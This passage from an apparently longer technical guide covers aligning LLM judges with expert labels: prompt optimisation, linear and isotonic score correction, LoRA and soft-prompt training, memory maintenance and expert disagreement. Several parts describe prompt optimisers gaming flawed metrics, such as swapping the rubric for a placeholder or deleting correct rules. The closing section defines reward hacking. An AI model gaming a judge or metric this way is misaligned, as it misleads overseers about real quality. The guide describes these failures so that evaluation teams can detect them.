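| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on the score for a similar leak in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
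| 6 | Judge gives its reasons before its score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi's numbers are too small to establish either of the report's conclusions, that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output worked. Round 6 matched three more directories than the original prompt and five more than round 5. Even if the new order fixed five and spoiled none, an exact paired test would give $p = 2(1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$. Asking for reasons first is still worth trying because it is easy. The failure of the rubric edits is weak evidence about an expert's corrections, because two of the four edits concerned a single kind of fault that may have been rare.

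Optimisers also exploit mistakes in the metric. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a 3 for everything. Since most human scores were near 3, the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder.

Wrong labels do similar damage. In one of Wahi's contract suites, a software fault marked some violations as compliant, even where the reviewer's written comment described the violation. An optimiser revising the contract-checking agent's prompt then deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match those labels. Checking the labels against the comments would have caught the fault. The team should also read the winning prompt before testing it on the held-out set.

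### Correcting the judge's scores

If the judge's main fault is that it scores too high, the team can leave the prompt alone and adjust the numbers. Suppose the shop's judge and the support lead each score five replies from 1 to 5:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Support lead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

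The judge averages 4 and the lead 3, so the judge is a point too generous. It also squeezes its scores into the top of the scale. A *linear correction* handles both problems by fitting a straight line to the labelled replies:

$$\hat{e} = a + bj, \qquad b = \frac{s_{je}}{s_j^2}, \qquad a = \bar{e} - b\bar{j}$$

Here $j$ is the judge's score, $\hat{e}$ is the estimate of the expert's score, and the other symbols mean the same as in the concordance coefficient. For each reply, we multiply the judge's score minus the judge's average by the lead's score minus the lead's average. These products add up to 6, and the squared distances of the judge's scores from their average add up to 4. So $b = 6/4 = 1.5$, $a = 3 - 1.5 \times 4 = -3$, and the correction is $\hat{e} = 1.5j - 3$. This correction reduces the mean absolute error on these replies from 1 to 0.4.

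Now the judge scores two new replies. One is long and detailed but cold, and the judge gives it a 5 while the lead gives it a 2. The other is short and reassuring, and both give it a 4. The correction turns the judge's scores into 4.5 and 3. The cold reply still scores higher, and the average error on the pair rises from 1.5 to 1.75. Choosing a different line can't fix the ranking, because a positive $b$ always keeps the judge's original order and a negative $b$ would reverse every other pair along with this one.

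*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It replaces the line with any set of steps that never goes down as the judge's score goes up. To fit it, a program averages the expert's scores at each level of the judge's score, then merges neighbouring levels wherever the averages are in the wrong order. With 16 labelled replies, the result might be:

| Judge's score | Replies | Support lead's average | Isotonic correction |
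|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The lead prefers the replies that the judge scored 3 to those it scored 4. Isotonic regression can turn a wrong order into a tie but can't reverse it, so it gives both groups their combined average, $(6 \times 2.5 + 4 \times 2.0)/10 = 2.3$.

AutoRefine directly compares correcting scores with rewriting the prompt. Its judge scored each code change and passed those above a threshold. The simplest correction, moving the threshold, raised Scott's pi only from 0.36 to 0.42, even when the best threshold was chosen on the test set. Rewriting the prompt raised it to 0.60, so most of that gain must have come from a different ranking of the code changes.

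A judge that only passes or fails replies offers even less to correct. Before alignment, the shop's judge passed 34 of the 40 held-out replies, and the support lead agreed on 23 of those. Correcting the scores can turn "pass" into "a 68% chance that the lead would pass it", but it can't identify which 11 of the 34 the lead would fail.

The same figures do give a better estimate of the chatbot's overall quality. If the judge passes 850 of 1,000 replies, the lead would probably pass about $850 \times 23/34 = 575$ of those and $150 \times 1/6 = 25$ of the 150 that the judge failed. The corrected pass rate is 60% instead of 85%. That may be enough for a manager's monthly report, provided the labelled sample resembles the current replies.

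### How many labels a correction needs

A linear correction requires estimating only two numbers, and a constant adjustment requires one. If the gap between the judge's score and the expert's has a standard deviation of one point across replies, we can estimate the average gap from 20 labels to within about $1.96/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.44$ points with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to correct a judge that is a full point too generous, but barely enough to detect a bias of half a point. Eighty labels would halve the uncertainty.

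Zhu and colleagues tested corrections on panels drawn from seven LLM judges. Their simpler methods averaged or weighted the judges' verdicts, then mapped the result to human labels, often with isotonic regression. The table shows the mean squared error on test items after fitting with the fewest and the most labels. SummEval contains scores for summaries, and the other three datasets contain choices between two responses.

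| Dataset | Error with fewest labels | Error with most labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.0238 (50 labels) | 0.0225 (800 labels) |
| LLMBar | 0.2285 (20 labels) | 0.1857 (300 labels) |
| SummEval | 0.0511 (32 labels) | 0.0435 (800 labels) |
| Arena100K | 0.2383 (50 labels) | 0.2324 (400 labels) |

More labels helped noticeably on LLMBar and SummEval, but 16 times as many reduced the error on RewardBench by only about 5%. Correction can't add information that is missing from the judges' verdicts. On Arena100K, which records people's preferences between chatbots, the panel did hardly better with any number of labels than always predicting a 50% chance for each response, which would give an error of 0.25.

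A more flexible method, which looked up the average human label for each combination of verdicts, had higher error than the simpler methods in 16 of the 20 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. The lookup can capture cases where two judges' verdicts together carry information that neither carries alone. But if each of seven judges can choose either response or call a tie, there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, and most never appear in a small sample.

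The label counts in the table leave out another 100 to 300 labels that Zhu and colleagues used to rank the judges, and the same number again to choose the final combination, so the LLMBar result with "20 labels" took 220 in total. For moderate budgets, they suggest spending a quarter of the labels on ranking judges, half on fitting and a quarter on choosing. A team with one judge can avoid most of this extra labelling by deciding on a linear correction in advance and using all its labels for fitting, apart from the held-out set. It would then probably need closer to 30 to 100 labelled examples, the number of essays that was enough in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

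A team that plans to both optimise the prompt and correct the scores should finalise the prompt first. For example, a new prompt rule about reassurance will lower the scores of cold replies, and a correction fitted to the old prompt would then lower them again.

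## Training the judge on labelled data

A team with hundreds or thousands of labels can train the judge's model to give the expert's verdicts, rather than leaving the model unchanged and rewriting its prompt or correcting its scores. The trained judge may need no rules or past cases in its prompt, but nobody can read the standards it has learned.

### What each method changes

During training, a program shows the judge labelled items and measures how much probability it gave to the expert's labels. If $x_i$ is an item and $y_i$ is its label, training reduces

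$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

by making many small changes to a set of numbers. The main methods differ in which numbers they can change.

*Full fine-tuning* can change all of the model's weights, often billions of them.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of them. A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ weight matrix $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with $W + BA$, where $B$ is, say, $4{,}096 \times 16$ and $A$ is $16 \times 4{,}096$. $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as $W$. The additions form an *adapter*, which the team can store separately from the model.

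A *soft prompt* changes the model's input instead. A language model normally converts each piece of text in its prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) by looking it up in a fixed table. A soft prompt is a short series of extra vectors that training can set to any values, so they need not correspond to any words. A soft prompt of 32 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, also contains 131,072 numbers, but that is its full size, whereas a LoRA adapter usually modifies many matrices. The model stays frozen, as in prompting, but the team needs labels and a training run, as in fine-tuning.

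LoRA usually performs almost as well as full fine-tuning. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, trained judges of search results with both methods. Accuracy and recall were the same, but precision was 0.05 to 0.1 lower with LoRA.

Another option is to adjust the vectors midway through a frozen model. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) did this on 14 benchmarks and raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. It trained about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning, but matched human scores somewhat less closely than fine-tuning did.

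### Prometheus, JudgeLM and the problem of new tasks

Researchers began fine-tuning open models as judges in 2023, partly to avoid depending on GPT-4. JudgeLM was trained to compare two responses and Prometheus to score one response against a given criterion, both using verdicts generated by GPT-4.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested these judges on each other's tasks:

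| Judge | Choosing the better response (JudgeLM's test) | Scoring one response (Prometheus's test) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% correct | Correlation of 0.40 |
| Prometheus 13B | 54.2% correct | Correlation of 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% correct | Correlation of 0.74 |

Each trained judge did well on its own task and poorly on the other, while GPT-4 did fairly well on both. GPT-4 also supplied the correct answers for both tests, so the results measure how well a judge agrees with GPT-4, not with experts.

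The trained judges were also easily misled by polished writing. On four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer was more polished, JudgeLM picked the right one 23% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time.

New instructions had little effect on the trained judges, which is the most worrying result for a team that wants to keep correcting its judge. JudgeLM kept to its old format when asked to explain before giving a verdict. Telling Prometheus which quality to assess made little difference to its accuracy. A support lead who added "Reassure the customer first" to such a judge's prompt might see no change.

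Huang and colleagues also argue that only the closed models benefit from examples in the prompt, but their figures don't support this well. Examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%, but on another test they lowered GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%. The trained judges were also much smaller than GPT-4, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

Later work confirms that trained judges do best on material close to their training data. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, fine-tuned a model only to check whether a text matches the data it describes, and it predicted errors better than prompted judges did. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most of the trained judges it tested had trouble with responses from newer models, and all of them lost some accuracy on questions they had not seen in training. A shop that upgrades its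 chatbot could have the same problem, because its judge would have been trained on the old chatbot's replies.

### A soft prompt for judging shop chatbots

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) tests soft prompts on almost the same kind of data as the shop's. Its dataset, FairBotBench, contains conversations between customers and e-commerce chatbots. Three annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation, with 5 as the best score for each. The researchers trained on 9,615 replies, using the rounded average score as the label, and tested on 1,941 others.

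They used four open models: Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model and each of the three qualities, they trained a separate soft prompt of 32 vectors and placed it before a short written rubric. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Large differences lower it more than small ones.

Soft prompts improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and quality. With them, Qwen 3.5 9B also outperformed both hosted judges, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. The researchers tried two ways of initialising the vectors and, for each combination, reported the one that did better on the test set, so the results are slightly optimistic. This matters little for Qwen 3.5 9B, whose scores hardly varied between training runs.

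However, the starting point was very low. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.539 on toxicity, partly because it read the scale backwards, an easy mistake when a "toxicity" score of 5 means "not toxic". With the longer guideline written for the human annotators, which explicitly states that 1 is worst and 5 is best, its alpha was 0.644 without training. The soft prompt averaged 0.752 over three training runs, so the guideline alone achieved about 92% of the soft prompt's improvement over the short rubric.

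The hosted judges received only the short rubric, so the comparison is between a judge trained on 9,615 labels and two judges without examples or the full guideline. It shows that a small open model can become a good judge of one kind of data, but not that training beats a well-written prompt on a stronger model.

Two controls tested what the soft prompts had learned:

- *Untrained vectors.* The researchers put 32 random vectors before the rubric. The trained vectors did better in nearly every case, with one exception for Llama 3.2 1B on bias. But random vectors sometimes improved the worst judges too, so part of the gain over the starting point may come from disturbing a bad habit, such as giving almost every reply the same score.
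- *No rubric.* The researchers removed the written rubric and trained the vectors alone. Qwen 3.5 9B did slightly better without it, by 0.028 to 0.082, while Llama 3.1 8B's alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583. This test forced the judge to choose one of the five scores, which may explain Qwen's small gain.

The researchers also tried the toxicity prompts on 940 items from ToxiGen, a dataset of isolated statements rather than customer conversations. Three of the four models had a negative alpha before training, and all four improved. The highest alphas after training were 0.619 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B. So the soft prompts learned something that applies beyond shop chatbots, though that may have been largely which end of the scale means "toxic".

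The study doesn't compare soft prompts with LoRA or test how few labels would be enough. A support lead would need about 80 hours to label 9,615 replies at 30 seconds each. Each label was also an average over three people, not one person's verdict.

### Training on a teacher's explanations

Labels contain no reasons, so some methods have another model supply them. Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, describe one such method from Apple, called Exp-Eval. It trains two LoRA adapters, an explainer and a rater, on about 70,000 human-rated items:

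1. A large teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, picks a few criteria for the task. It then writes a short explanation and a score for each criterion on every training item.
2. The rater learns to predict the human rating from the item and the teacher's explanation.
3. The explainer learns to write explanations like the teacher's.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the explainer. If $e$ is its explanation of an item $x$ and $r$ is the human rating, its reward rises with $\log p(r \mid x, e)$, the rater's log-probability for the correct rating.

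After training, the two adapters can judge new items without the teacher. With Gemma 2 9B as the underlying model, their ratings had these Spearman correlations (a measure of how similarly two sets of scores rank the items) with human ratings:

| Judge | Accuracy of news summaries | Success of attempts to elicit harmful answers | Readers' ratings of books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.199 |
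| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 0.464 | 0.638 | 0.205 |
| Gemma trained on ratings only | 0.246 | 0.672 | 0.286 |
| Exp-Eval without step 4 | 0.464 | 0.665 | 0.251 |
| Exp-Eval | 0.480 | 0.709 | 0.346 |

Explanations helped most on summaries, where the judges had trained on Reddit posts but were tested on news articles. On the other two tasks, training only to imitate the teacher's explanations worked slightly worse than training on ratings alone, and Exp-Eval did better only with the reinforcement learning. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on summaries could be due to chance. Exp-Eval also averaged eight ratings per item, which probably gave it a small advantage over judges that rated each item once.

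Unlike an expert's correction, a teacher's explanation can't supply a rule that only the expert knows. The model-written critiques in the Megagon study have the same limitation. For the late birthday parcel, the teacher might write that the reply is accurate and polite and gives a delivery date, even though the support lead labelled it "fail". Step 4 could eventually lead the explainer to mention reassurance, if that helped to predict the labels.

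Nobody has checked with people whether Exp-Eval's explanations are useful. An LLM judge accepted 99.9% of those about books, but it still accepted 84.6% after the researchers replaced the text for two criteria with generic filler.

A version of Exp-Eval based on Qwen3 14B scored 76.6% on RewardBench 2, a general test for judges, compared with 72.3% for GPT-4.1. This is better generalisation than Huang and colleagues found in 2024, though GPT-4.1 is now old and the researchers had added general-purpose training data for this test. Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit new tasks with few human ratings, as is usual when an expert has just started correcting a judge.

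### Memory and training with the same number of labels

No study appears to compare a judge that has a memory of an expert's corrections with one trained on the same items. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) states in general terms that fine-tuning on $n$ examples beats a memory of $N$ examples when fine-tuning has the lower expected error on new items. Finding the point where one method overtakes the other would require measuring both with 10, 50, 200 and more corrections from a real expert.

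*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares training with prompt optimisation under a limited budget of expert feedback. But the feedback comes from a language model standing in for the expert, and the aim is to improve a model that writes research plans and stories, not to align a judge.

The nearest comparison for judges is by Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*. They adapted four judges to choose between two responses in 17 datasets, with labels from people, AI models and benchmarks. Besides LoRA, they tested a method called *reweighting*. The frozen judge compares the responses on up to 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail, and a logistic regression learns from the labels how much each quality should count. They also turned the six most influential qualities into a written rubric. The table shows agreement with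 the labels on new pairs:

| Method | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted judge | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| LoRA, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| Rubric based on all 35,156 labels | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| LoRA, all 35,156 labels | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

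With 256 labels per dataset (4,352 in total), LoRA helped one judge by about two points, hurt another by as much and hardly changed the other two. With all the labels, LoRA beat the rubric on every judge, by 0.4 to 6.1 points. This suggests that training is a poor use of a few hundred labels, but that with tens of thousands it can teach a judge more than a short rubric can. However, a program wrote the rubric from the labels, so the rubric contains nothing an expert might have added in words.

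Reweighting would be worth trying at the shop. The judge could answer separate questions about accuracy, reassurance and next steps, and the shop could use about 100 labels to set the weight of each answer. This can change which of two replies ranks higher, which adjusting a single overall score can't do. But someone has to think of reassurance before they can ask the judge about it, and a written correction is a good way to find such a quality.

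Gienapp and colleagues had much better results with few labels. In search-engine evaluation, one assessor typically decides which documents are relevant to a topic. The researchers started from a small model that already ranked search results and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each topic on that assessor's labels. Alpha was 0.81 with 64 labels and 0.88 with 256. Five prompted LLMs reached only 0.32 to 0.58, even when their prompts included eight of the labels.

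This is encouraging evidence that training can capture one person's standard, but the comparison is uneven because the adapters learned from at least eight times as many labels as the LLMs received. The researchers also calculated alpha on all the labels, which seem to include the ones used for training. Each adapter is valid for only one topic. The shop's equivalent would be separate judges for late parcels, refunds and locked accounts, each with its own 64 or more labels.

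### When training pays for itself

A trained judge costs more to set up, while a memory adds text to every prompt. Training becomes cheaper after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{memory}}}{k \times p}$$

judgements, where the two $C$ terms are the set-up costs, $k$ is the number of extra tokens the memory adds and $p$ is the price per token. These invented figures suit a shop of moderate size:

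| Set-up cost | Trained judge | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time at $60 an hour | $250 (500 labels, 30 seconds each) | $100 (50 corrections, two minutes each) |
| Engineer's time | $1,000 | $200 |
| Computing | $50 | Under $1 |
| Total | $1,300 | About $300 |

Suppose the memory's extra tokens cost $0.0004 per judgement, as in the earlier MemAlign example. Then $N = 1{,}000/0.0004 = 2.5$ million judgements. At 3,000 replies a day, training would take about 2.3 years to pay for itself.

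The time to break even depends heavily on price and volume. With a judge model that costs ten times as much per token, the break-even point falls to 250,000 judgements, or 12 weeks. With the cheaper model at 100,000 replies a day, breaking even takes 25 days. More labels raise the break-even point. With 9,615 labels, as in the soft-prompt study, the expert's time alone would cost about $4,800, and breaking even would take roughly 14 million judgements.

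### Costs the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the expert's standards never change. At 3,000 replies a day, training saves $438 a year in tokens. If each retraining costs $400 for new labels, computing and an engineer's time, one retraining a year reduces the saving to $38, and the extra $1,000 takes about 26 years to recover. With two a year, training never pays for itself. When the standards change, the team can update a memory by adding a few corrections.

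Running the trained judge may also cost money. Renting a graphics processor at $1 an hour costs $24 a day, compared with $1.20 for the memory's extra tokens. The team would no longer pay for its hosted judge, but if each hosted judgement costs $0.002 in total, renting the processor is cheaper only above 12,000 judgements a day. Small adapters like those of Gienapp and colleagues avoid much of this expense because they can run on ordinary computers. A trained judge also avoids the delay of searching a memory.

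Training also requires access to the model. Some companies let customers fine-tune their hosted models, but a soft prompt normally requires a model the team can run itself, because hosted services accept text and not arbitrary vectors. An adapter or soft prompt works only with the model it was trained on, so the team has to train again when a better model comes out. If the team uses written rules instead, it can give the new model the same rules and test whether they still help.

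A team that runs its own model is protected from unannounced changes by a vendor, like the upgrade that disrupted MagicSchool's judge of factual accuracy. But the team doesn't have to train the model to get this protection, because it can give an open model a memory instead.

Nobody can read the trained numbers, and this drawback is the hardest to quantify. If the support lead labels a reply wrongly, the mistake affects thousands of numbers, and the usual remedy is to fix the label and retrain. With a memory, the lead can delete the faulty rule instead. Reweighting also learns from labels, but it is a partial exception because anyone can see how much weight it gives each quality.

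A team could try to get both benefits by training the judge on its old labels and keeping a memory for new corrections. But *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that fine-tuning often weakens a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Including examples in the training prompts can preserve this ability, depending on which examples are used. With random examples, the model learned to make little use of even a very relevant case, and with only similar ones, it tended to copy their labels blindly. Mixing similar and contrasting examples avoided both problems.

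## Maintaining the memory as feedback accumulates

The main advantage of a memory over training is that the team can edit it. But by the time a correction needs changing, it may be reflected in several places, such as a stored record, a rule and the team's test labels.

### Changed minds, wrong records and expired policies

The right edit depends on why a correction no longer holds. Suppose the support lead used to fail any refund reply that gave no exact date but now accepts "within a week". The old records were right when the lead wrote them, and many need only a new label and comment. Before editing them, the team should confirm that the lead's standard has really changed and that this is not just the lead's usual inconsistency.

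If the lead misread an order and failed a good reply, the record was never right, and the team should correct or delete it.

Policies can also expire. Over Christmas, the shop accepts returns for 60 days instead of 30. In February that rule stops applying, but the December verdicts based on it are still correct. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes *invalidating* a memory, which records that it no longer holds, from *forgetting* it, which limits access to it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps old versions for auditing but leaves them out of normal retrieval. MLflow's guide doesn't mention expiry dates for MemAlign, so the shop would have to put an end date on the record, remove it from the judge's memory on that day, and keep a copy elsewhere.

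The lead also has to relabel any held-out replies whose right verdict changes under a new standard before the team tests the updated judge. Otherwise, if the new refund standard changes the verdict on 6 of the 40 replies, a judge that has learned it perfectly will appear to lose 15 percentage points of agreement.

### Removing a record from MemAlign

MLflow gives a short procedure for removing feedback:

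1. The team tags the traces that contain the outdated or incorrect feedback.
2. It searches for all traces with that tag.
3. It passes them to `unalign`, which removes the knowledge derived from them and returns an updated judge.

The team then has to test the updated judge and put it into use. Deleting the trace itself is a separate operation and, according to Databricks' *Delete Traces*, is irreversible. `unalign` takes the traces as its input, so the team should run it before deleting them. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, the team needs to do both.

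A correction is harder to withdraw when it is one of several sources for a rule. Earlier, the shop distilled records 1, 2 and 4 into a rule that a reply about a late parcel must reassure the customer before explaining, and that "Thank you for your patience" is not reassurance. Suppose the lead now decides that the phrase is acceptable and withdraws record 2. Deleting the whole rule would remove a requirement that records 1 and 4 still support, but if the team keeps it unchanged, the judge will continue to reject a phrase the lead accepts. The best option is to rewrite the rule from records 1 and 4, which keeps the requirement and drops the detail about the phrase. MLflow's guide doesn't specify whether `unalign` deletes, keeps or rewrites such a rule, so the team should compare the list of guidelines before and after running it.

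Rewriting can also lose information that was never in a record. The shop later widened this rule to cover all worrying problems because the lead said so in answer to a question. Unless the team stored that answer as a source, a rule rewritten from the two parcel records may cover only parcels again.

Deleting a record from an agent's memory can leave its information in summaries made from it. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original record left as much of its information in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary, deleting it, or replacing it with a marker each fixed this. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) also recovered no deleted information after removing every derived summary, but its test had a complete list of which summaries came from which sources. Without such a list, a team can't know which summaries to remove.

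Strict removal can be very destructive. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), an agent's derived memories had so many sources that forgetting a random 1% of conversation turns erased 74.8% of them. If a memory has $f$ sources and each source has a probability $p$ of deletion, the memory survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

At $p = 0.01$, a memory with 4 sources survives 96% of the time and one with 140 sources survives 24% of the time. On two of the conversations, the researchers had the model write memories from four turns at a time without seeing earlier memories, which cut the loss at $p = 0.01$ from 64.4% to 3.9%.

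The same trade-off applies to distillation. If the reflection model receives all 50 of the shop's records whenever it writes a rule, any record could have influenced any rule, even one that lists only three sources. Checking the rules that list the record is probably enough after an ordinary change of mind, but after a privacy request it's safer to assume that every rule is affected.

Rebuilding a small memory takes little time or compute. The shop can distil the remaining records from scratch, then check that the new wording hasn't changed other verdicts.

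### When experts disagree

Databricks' sample code for validating a judge uses only the first human label it finds on each trace. If two experts disagree about a reply, the judge's measured agreement with human labels depends on whose label comes first. A team with several experts should store each person's label separately and choose explicitly which ones to compare with the judge.

Averaging works when the experts share a standard and differ only by accident. Suppose three support leads would agree on every reply but each makes a random slip on 10% of them. The majority label is then wrong on only

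$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 2.8\%$$

of replies. If their standards differ, an average may represent nobody. One lead might give a brief reply a 1 for being curt, while another gives it a 5 for being efficient. The average of 3 would describe it as mediocre, which neither of them thinks.

Having each expert relabel some replies can show whether experts disagree because they label inconsistently or because they have different standards. If they disagree with each other barely more than with their own earlier labels, averaging is reasonable. If each expert is consistent but they still disagree with each other, their standards probably differ.

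Separate judges make sense when each standard applies to a different area. For example, one lead may handle business customers who want short answers, while another handles members of the public. Each judge then learns from fewer corrections, although the two can share the rules both leads agree on.

When two experts' differing standards apply to the same replies, the experts have to agree on a policy before their feedback is combined. Otherwise, the combined feedback can make the judge worse, as may have happened with data exploration in the Genie Code study.

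### An unstable verdict

Suppose the shop's memory contains these two records about late parcels. In both cases, the courier caused the delay and the chatbot's reply began with "We're sorry for the delay".

| Expert | Customer | Label | Written correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support lead | Worried | Pass | "Good. Always apologise for a delay, whoever caused it." |
| Operations manager | Calm | Fail | "Don't apologise for the courier's delays. People then ask us for compensation." |

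Two more customers write about late parcels, and the chatbot sends both the same apology. In the simplified embeddings from the password example, whose three numbers represent accounts, deliveries and distress, the support lead's record is (0, 4, 3) and the manager's is (0, 5, 0).

| New message | Embedding | Similarity to the lead's record | Similarity to the manager's record | Label of the nearest record |
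|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My parcel is late." | (0, 4, 1) | 0.92 | 0.97 | Fail |
| "My parcel is late and I'm a bit worried." | (0, 4, 2) | 0.98 | 0.89 | Pass |

A judge that retrieves and follows one record fails the first reply and passes the second. Neither expert would make that distinction, since the lead would pass both and the manager would fail both.

Retrieving five records would put both corrections in the prompt, along with any rules distilled from them. The verdict would then depend less on the customer's wording, but the judge would still have contradictory instructions. If it passed such a reply 60% of the time, two runs on the same reply would give different verdicts with a probability of $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$. Taking the majority of five runs wouldn't help much, because the verdict would still vary, passing the reply 68% of the time. Even if the majority verdict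 were always the same, it would settle the shop's policy on apologies only by accident.

Separate judges wouldn't help here either. If a reply has to satisfy both, no reply about a courier's delay can pass.

The team should instead show both experts the same reply and ask what would change their minds. The manager may object only to accepting blame, while the lead may only want sympathy. In that case, they could agree that "I'm sorry you're still waiting" passes and "We're sorry for our mistake" fails. If they can't agree, whoever is responsible for the shop's policy has to decide. The team then removes or relabels the record that conflicts with the decision, rewrites the rules based on that record, and runs the judge on both replies several times to check that its verdicts are now stable.

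### What happens as the memory grows

Contradictions like this become more likely as a memory grows, but growth can also help. Databricks reports that in its Genie Spaces experiments, adding past examples and conversations to the memory greatly improved an agent that writes SQL queries. With real conversation logs, much of the benefit came early. The agent's average number of reasoning steps fell from about 19 to 4.3 after the first batch and then stayed level.

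Databricks also gave agents a store of existing company knowledge, such as descriptions of database tables and business terms. This raised accuracy by about 10% on two benchmarks, mostly on questions that required knowing the company's vocabulary or what particular columns contained. A judge that checks facts might also benefit from a reference table, such as the courier's delivery schedule.

These experiments tested data agents rather than judges. An agent that learns where the revenue figures are can use that fact in many later queries, while a judge may never again need a correction about an unusual complaint. The results also cover only the period while a memory is filling up. Databricks doesn't report what happens after a year, when policies have changed and some records are out of date.

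One problem with large memories is that some entries are wrong from the start. Databricks has seen agents cite incorrect notebooks from their own earlier runs, then reuse the results with even more confidence. A judge could reinforce its own mistakes in the same way if the team stored its verdicts as past cases without an expert checking them, since wrong labels can bias a model's later decisions towards those labels.

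Other memories go stale. For example, an agent may keep using last quarter's table names after someone has renamed or deleted the tables. Databricks recommends recording where each memory came from and how recent it is, estimating confidence in it, and periodically checking that it still holds. For the shop, this could mean asking the support lead to review all the rules every few months, starting with those that contain prices, dates or courier names.

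A correct record can also go unused because the judge never retrieves it. An agent has to decide what to look up before it knows what its memory contains, so it may never search for a useful record. MemAlign searches automatically, but a record still has no effect unless it ranks among the five most similar. With 500 records, the judge receives only 1% of its memory each time. The team can log which records the judge retrieves, then write a test reply that should bring up each one that never appears. The test will show whether the record is about a rare problem or the search is failing to find it.

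### Changing the judge's model

Databricks calls the language model a "swappable reasoning engine" because a new model can read the same memory and benefit from it immediately. But Yao and colleagues found that models respond differently to the same past cases, so the benefit isn't guaranteed.

Corrections also compensate for the old model's weaknesses. If the old judge was too lenient about vague replies, the support lead might have written, "Be suspicious of any reply without a delivery date." A stricter model given the same correction could fail a reply that honestly says the date isn't known yet, which the lead didn't intend.

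The team should therefore test the new model both with and without the memory. On the shop's 40 held-out replies, the number of verdicts that match the lead's might be:

| Judge model | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 28 | 34 |
| New | 35 | 33 |

If the team had tested the new model only with the memory, it would have concluded that the new model was slightly worse. The result without the memory suggests that the new model is fine and the memory no longer helps it. But a difference of two replies could easily be luck. The next step is to look at the replies whose verdicts changed and find a rule or record that explains the changes. The team can then remove that rule or record and test again on other labelled replies.

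Changing the embedding model also requires a test, even if the judge stays the same. The team has to re-embed every stored record, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. The nearest cases may change, and any minimum similarity threshold will need a new value.

### Using the judge to improve the chatbot

Once a judge agrees well with the expert, a team can use it to improve the product. Databricks used its aligned judges to find and fix gaps in Genie Code's guidance on machine learning. *Judge Alignment & Prompt Optimization*, a guide to using MemAlign and GEPA together, has GEPA rewrite an agent's prompt to score better with the aligned judge. According to the guide, the agent then improves in the ways experts care about.

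That is true only where the judge and the experts agree. An optimiser selects for whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. In a harmless example from Databricks' *Optimize prompts using custom scorers*, a judge that rewards markdown formatting leads to a prompt that produces more markdown, whether or not customers want it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score for a response $y$ as

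$$J(y) = r(y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r$ is the response's true quality, $B$ is the judge's bias and $\epsilon$ is random noise. An optimiser can raise $J$ by raising either $r$ or $B$. *Reward hacking* occurs when the score rises through $B$ while true quality stays the same or falls.

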